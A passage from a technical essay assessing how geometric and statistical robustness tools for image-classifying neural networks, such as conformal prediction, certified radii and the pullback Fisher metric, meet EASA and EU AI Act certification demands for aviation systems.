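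The uncertainty estimates are still not guarantees. With finite data, they depend on the approximation and on which weights the developer considered plausible before training. If the system reports 95% confidence for each of a thousand images, the method doesn't ensure that about 950 of the predictions are right. The estimates can help a pilot or a monitoring system decide when to distrust the network, but someone has to test them on real data first.

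### Conformal prediction needs no geometry

Conformal prediction can turn any such uncertainty score into a guarantee about future outputs. For the runway classifier, the score of an image could be 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the correct class. An engineer computes this score for 999 new labelled images and takes the 990th smallest as a threshold. For each later image, the system outputs every class whose score is at most the threshold. This set may contain only "vehicle" for a clear image, or both "person" and "nothing" for an unclear one.

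If the new image is exchangeable with the 999 others, the set contains the correct class with probability at least 99%. This holds for any network, however badly trained, and any score the engineer fixed beforehand. A Riemannian Laplace approximation or the pullback Fisher metric could supply the score, and a better score would probably make the sets smaller.

The 99% is an average over the calibration images and future images. With 999 calibration images, the system's actual success rate may easily be 98.5% or 99.5%. The rate can also vary greatly between conditions. If 5% of landings are at night, the system could include the correct class for every daytime image but only 80% of night images, and still meet the overall 99%. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night if they have enough images of each.

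An attack breaks the exchangeability between the new image and the calibration images, so Gendler and colleagues combined conformal prediction with randomised smoothing in 2022. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and is averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, changing the image by a vector of length r moves Φ⁻¹ of the average score by at most r/σ. Raising the threshold by that amount on the Φ⁻¹ scale preserves the guarantee for altered images. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a threshold of 0.90 would become 0.96, which makes the prediction sets larger. A practical version must also allow for the error in estimating the average from a finite number of noisy copies. The new image before the attack must still be exchangeable with the calibration images.

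## How far do these tools meet what certification authorities ask for?

EASA, the European aviation authority, wants evidence about every stage of a network's life, from the collection of its training data to its operation on an aircraft's computer. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, calls this process learning assurance. The paper, which is guidance and not law, covers networks that assist people or cooperate with them but excludes those that keep learning in service.

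A developer first has to define the network's operating limits, which EASA calls the operational design domain. For a runway camera, these would include the weather, the time of day, and the brightness, contrast and blur of the images. The range allowed for one condition may depend on another. For example, the network might have to recognise vehicles at 500 metres in clear air but only at 200 metres in fog.

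The developer then has to show that the network performs well on independent test data, and bound how much worse it could do on new data. The network's output must also be stable under small changes to any input inside the operating limits. Further tests cover adverse conditions, inputs outside the limits and inputs chosen to make the network fail. After converting the network for the aircraft's hardware, the developer has to check performance, stability and robustness again.

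In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also asks for explanations that give users, organisations and authorities the information they need to understand a system's function, limitations and outputs. How much explanation is enough depends on the safety and operational context.

### Which rules apply, and from when?

Industry bodies on both sides of the Atlantic are writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes its seventh draft. The first issue is for networks that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. It also stops at development assurance level C. (These levels run from E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety, to A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.)

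The runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues study is at level A, so this limit excludes it. They build their case instead on the Overarching Properties, a more general approach in which the developer argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. They say the approach needs further work before it is robust and practical across levels of criticality.

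Statistical evidence is much more useful at level C. European guidance for large aeroplanes generally allows "major" failures, the kind that level C covers, up to about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets that limit, from operation alone, would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, compared with three billion for the limit on catastrophic failures.

In August 2025, the committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026. It was then working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and had left human factors and information security out of the first issue. EUROCAE's list of planned documents gives June 2027 as the target for the supporting information.

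The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems in every industry. Its Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. The article gives no minimum radius or error rate, so we can't tell from it whether a certified radius of 0.14 would be enough.

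According to a document from the Council of the EU, the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

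The Act's high-risk duties apply to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules have to take those duties into account. (The Omnibus proposal that the European Parliament (2026) amended in March also covers this regulation.) An aircraft manufacturer therefore has to follow EASA's rulemaking more closely than the two dates.

EASA published its first proposal under this arrangement, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's page, the proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, describes the proposal as a generic framework and reports that a second one, planned for 2026, would add this framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

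EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which no person may be present. The geometric tools were mostly built for classifiers that stay fixed after training, so they best suit the older, narrower part of the guidance.

### Three obstacles

Shi-Garrier groups the new challenges for certification under three names: specifiability, traceability and innocuity.

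Specifiability means that the requirements describe the intended function correctly and completely. A network learns its function from data, so the training images are in effect part of its specification. If none of them shows a person lying on the runway, the specification has a gap. Geometric tools examine the trained network, so they are poorly suited to finding such gaps. Tron and Fioresi's results suggest that large eigenvalues of the pullback Fisher metric could indicate that an image is unfamiliar, but someone would first have to supply an image of the missing situation.

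Traceability is the link between requirements and code. SAE International and EUROCAE see a gap here, because people can't directly trace a machine-produced design to the needs it serves. Puechmorel's generalised pullback bundle includes the weights, but Puechmorel gives no theorem connecting the weights to predictions or requirements.

A more modest kind of traceability connects behaviour to requirements. Suppose the requirement is that moving the camera sideways by ten centimetres must not change the classification. The Fisher metric pulled back to the camera's position is directly relevant because it measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to camera movement. However, this is an approximation for small movements, and it doesn't show which weights are responsible.

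Innocuity means that the network introduces no unintended behaviour. In its guidance, EASA tries to build confidence in this by checking that the developer completed every step of data management and learning, and by asking for explanations during development. Tracing kernel leaves can prove that unintended behaviour exists, as it did when Grementieri and Fioresi found noise in which their network still recognised a digit. Failing to find any is very weak evidence of innocuity, because each search follows a curve through a leaf that can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

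### The demands and the tools

This table sets the main demands beside the geometric tools that bear on them, with the four grades of evidence from the beginning.

| Demand | Geometric tool | Grade of evidence | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise inputs outside the operating limits | Alarms based on Fisher eigenvalues or on the Fisher metric of the weights | Experimental finding | A limit on missed alarms, and tests against informed attackers |
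| Use data that represent the operating conditions | Eigenvalues as a distance between datasets | Experimental finding on one network | A way to separate unfamiliar data from low confidence |
| Bound the error on new data | PAC-Bayes bounds with weight noise shaped by the Fisher metric | Statement with a stated probability | Bounds tight enough to compete with a test set |
| Stay stable throughout the operating limits | Pullback Fisher metric | Approximation for small changes | A bound on the error away from the tested image |
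| The same | Networks with known Lipschitz constants | Proof around one image | Larger radii, and coverage between images |
| The same | Randomised smoothing | Statement with a stated probability around one image | The same, and enough computing power in flight |
| Withstand adverse and adversarial inputs | Attacks along the top eigenvector, in one or two steps | Experimental finding | Any assurance when the search finds nothing |
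| Explain outputs to users and investigators | Class tables, geodesic attributions and counterfactuals | Experimental finding | Trials with the people who need the explanations |
| Trace parameters to requirements | Pullback bundles that include the weights | None so far | A theorem or an experiment |
| Exclude unintended behaviour | Tracing kernel leaves | Experimental finding in practice | A way to search all the leaves |
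| Keep the network's properties on the aircraft's hardware | Fisher metric of the weights | Approximation for small changes | A bound on the effect of all rounding errors |

The two kinds of certified radius are the strongest entries, and neither uses the pullback Fisher metric. Most of this research began with that metric, and work on it has produced approximations and experimental findings.

Authorities don't always insist on a proof, though. The demand for a bound on new errors is a good example. EASA's guidance gives a classical formula, in which the gap between the training error and the true error is, with probability 1 − δ, less than

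√((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns the type of network could fit. If d is one million and n is 100 million images, the formula allows a gap of up to 23 percentage points. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that such bounds are often too large without an unreasonable amount of data, and for now it suggests using bounds computed from a large test set instead.

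### Stability, from requirement to evidence

An engineer might have to show that the Airbus runway classifier is stable to small perturbations inside its operating limits. Shi-Garrier distinguishes this from robustness outside those limits and from stability when the network's parameters change slightly. He also warns against treating this stability mainly as a security problem. Real attackers rarely have direct access to the network and usually have easier ways to do damage, while noise, sensor faults and human error can alter the input without an attacker.

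Under the guidance, the developer chooses the measure of stability and the acceptable level, but the size of the perturbations should represent the operating conditions. For example, camera noise with a standard deviation of two grey levels out of 255 in each pixel has a typical Euclidean length of 1.76 over 50,176 pixels. Even the ImageNet network that Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 1 could not guarantee a stable prediction under this noise.

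A certified radius is also a stricter test than this requirement, because it covers the worst possible change of a given length, while camera noise is random. The engineer could instead simulate the noise on one image 100,000 times and count the predictions. If they all agree, then with 99.9% confidence, the chance that such noise changes the prediction is below 7 in 100,000. This test uses no geometry, but the simulated noise has to resemble the camera's. Even then, at 30 images a second, a rate of 7 in 100,000 would mean an error about every eight minutes.

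A change in brightness, by contrast, affects all pixels together. Brightening every pixel by 1% of the full range is a change of Euclidean length 2.24. In the earlier simplified version of the Airbus network, the worst change of this length raised the "vehicle" logit by 5. But if half of the network's equally large weights are positive and half are negative, this brightening doesn't change the logit at all. The engineer therefore needs to know the network's sensitivity to brightness, because its sensitivity to the worst pixel change can be much higher.

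The pullback metric can supply this sensitivity at one image, to first order. Let B be the table of derivatives of the pixels with respect to a few physical variables, such as brightness, blur and the camera's position. The metric on these variables is

BᵀG_xB,

where G_x is the pullback Fisher metric on the pixels. With four variables, this is a 4 × 4 matrix, and each diagonal entry gives the squared Fisher length per unit of one variable. This is probably the most natural way to fit the Fisher metric to EASA's demand, because the perturbations are then the ones in the operating limits.

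Covering the whole range of operating conditions is the harder part of the demand. EASA's guidance is stricter here than for ordinary performance, where the developer has to cover all pairs of operating parameters. Ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, give 1,125 such pairs of ranges, and a single test image covers 45 of them. All ten parameters together give almost ten million combinations of ranges.

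Certified radii could in principle cover the images that lie between test images. Suppose the camera's sideways position can vary by 60 metres and its heading by 20 degrees, and that each metre or degree of movement changes the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 10. With a certified radius of 0.14 at every test image, an engineer would need one every 1.4 centimetres and every 0.014 degrees, or about six million images. Checking them at 1,000 images a second would take less than two hours.

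Adding two more variables, each with a range of 20 units and the same effect per unit, would raise the number to about 200 trillion, and the same computer would need more than 6,000 years. The calculation also assumes that a simulator can draw every image and that someone has proved how fast its images change. The proof would still apply only to simulated runways. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* works with changes of camera perspective directly, which avoids covering the space of pixels, but only for very small images.

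No network can be stable at every image. As a vehicle comes into view, the correct answer changes from "nothing" to "vehicle", so the network must have a decision boundary somewhere in between, and the certified radius shrinks to zero as images approach that boundary. The requirement must therefore specify where the network may change its answer, for example while the vehicle is smaller than a certain number of pixels. Someone who knows the operation has to choose this limit, because the metric does not determine which changes are correct.

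Finally, the engineer has to show that the network is still stable on the aircraft's computer, where rounding can change the logits slightly and so reduce the certified radius. Suppose a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a margin of 0.2, which gives a certified radius of 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. If rounding can change each logit by up to 0.01, the margin could be wrong by 0.02 at the original image and by another 0.02 at the altered one, so the safe radius falls to (0.2 − 0.04)/√2, or about 0.11.

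The engineer would end up with proofs around individual images, a probability statement about simulated noise, and many ordinary tests. In its guidance, EASA considers formal methods promising for testing robustness in adverse conditions but notes that they still seem limited to local evaluations. The Lipschitz certificates have improved since March 2024 but are still local.

### The record in aviation

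The geometric methods have come closest to an aviation application in Shi-Garrier's thesis, which covers both. He tested partial isometry, the training method based on the Fisher metric, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but used other methods for the air traffic applications.

One of Shi-Garrier's traffic models predicts air congestion by forecasting how complex the traffic will be in each part of the airspace, up to 40 minutes ahead in the examples he shows. The model is a recurrent network that takes a sequence of aircraft states as input. It was trained for accuracy, and he acknowledges that it isn't robust to noise or attacks.

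His second model is a transformer, which he tested on road traffic data. In one version, he treats the weights as uncertain and passes the mean and variance of each quantity through the layers to estimate how uncertain the output is. He describes these results as preliminary. The method might eventually help meet the demand to recognise unreliable outputs, but it doesn't use the pullback Fisher metric or its leaves.

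The thesis therefore gives no evidence about how well the Fisher metric works in an aviation system. The geometric method might still work on air traffic, but it would need a new derivation, because partial isometry was designed for classifiers and the congestion model predicts a map of numbers.

The other main experiments use the XOR problem, digits and small photographs, which are no closer to aviation. None of these tasks has operating limits, a failure rate or a user who depends on the answer, so the experiments can't show whether the tools would help a developer meet EASA's demands.

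Geometric tools also had few opportunities to contribute to the approval of a critical system. Shi-Garrier lists many applications of machine learning in civil aviation, from detecting damage to guiding aircraft during landing, but in 2024 the only ones in use were not safety-critical. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes a need for machine learning in tasks such as perception in poor visibility. It also identifies open issues to settle before machine learning can enter safety-critical systems.

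Aviation adopts new software methods slowly. Object-oriented programming had been common for decades before the aviation standards covered it in 2011. Shi-Garrier explains that a new method requires new processes, so its benefits have to far exceed its costs. A geometric tool's absence from an approved system would therefore be weak evidence against the tool, especially since much of this research is less than ten years old.

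### Can the tools help without a proof?

Supporters can reply that a tool can be useful without proving anything. Shi-Garrier argues that studying attacks and defences helps researchers measure a network's vulnerability, reduce it and assess its effect on safety. He also considers verification worthwhile for networks that nobody intends to certify.

In its guidance, EASA asks for adversarial test cases that don't come from the requirements, and suggests finding them with a program that imitates an attacker. The developer could then add the harmful inputs to the data and retrain the network. Such a program could use an attack along the top eigenvector of the Fisher metric, or the two-step attack of Tron and colleagues.

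Such a search is also easier to trust than a program that issues certificates. In its conference paper, EASA says that AI-based tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. The same reasoning applies to geometric programs. An engineer can verify a harmful image by running the network on it, but no number of runs can confirm a certified radius. The flawed program described by Brau and colleagues shows that wrong certificates are a real danger. The search loses this advantage if the developer wants to use its failure to find a harmful image as evidence of safety.

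The reply is right in principle, but the geometric tools must also be judged against other ways of guiding design and testing. In the comparisons so far, AutoAttack found more harmful images than the two-step method at most of the medium sizes, and adversarial training protected networks much better than partial isometry. AutoAttack and adversarial training are currently the better choices for a developer who has time for only one attack and one defence.

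Shi-Garrier warns that robustness, explainability and accuracy can conflict, so solving each problem separately doesn't guarantee a trustworthy system. His own partial isometry method, for example, lost a lot of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a runway application, that loss could easily matter more than the added robustness.

The case for the tools is stronger where they do what attacks on pixels can't. For example, the metric on physical variables could show that a network is unusually sensitive to the camera's position at dusk, and an engineer could then collect more images and test more positions at dusk. The approximation wouldn't need to be exact, because the new tests would measure the network's errors directly. A developer could check whether the metric is worth the effort by comparing how many failures the same number of tests finds with and without it.
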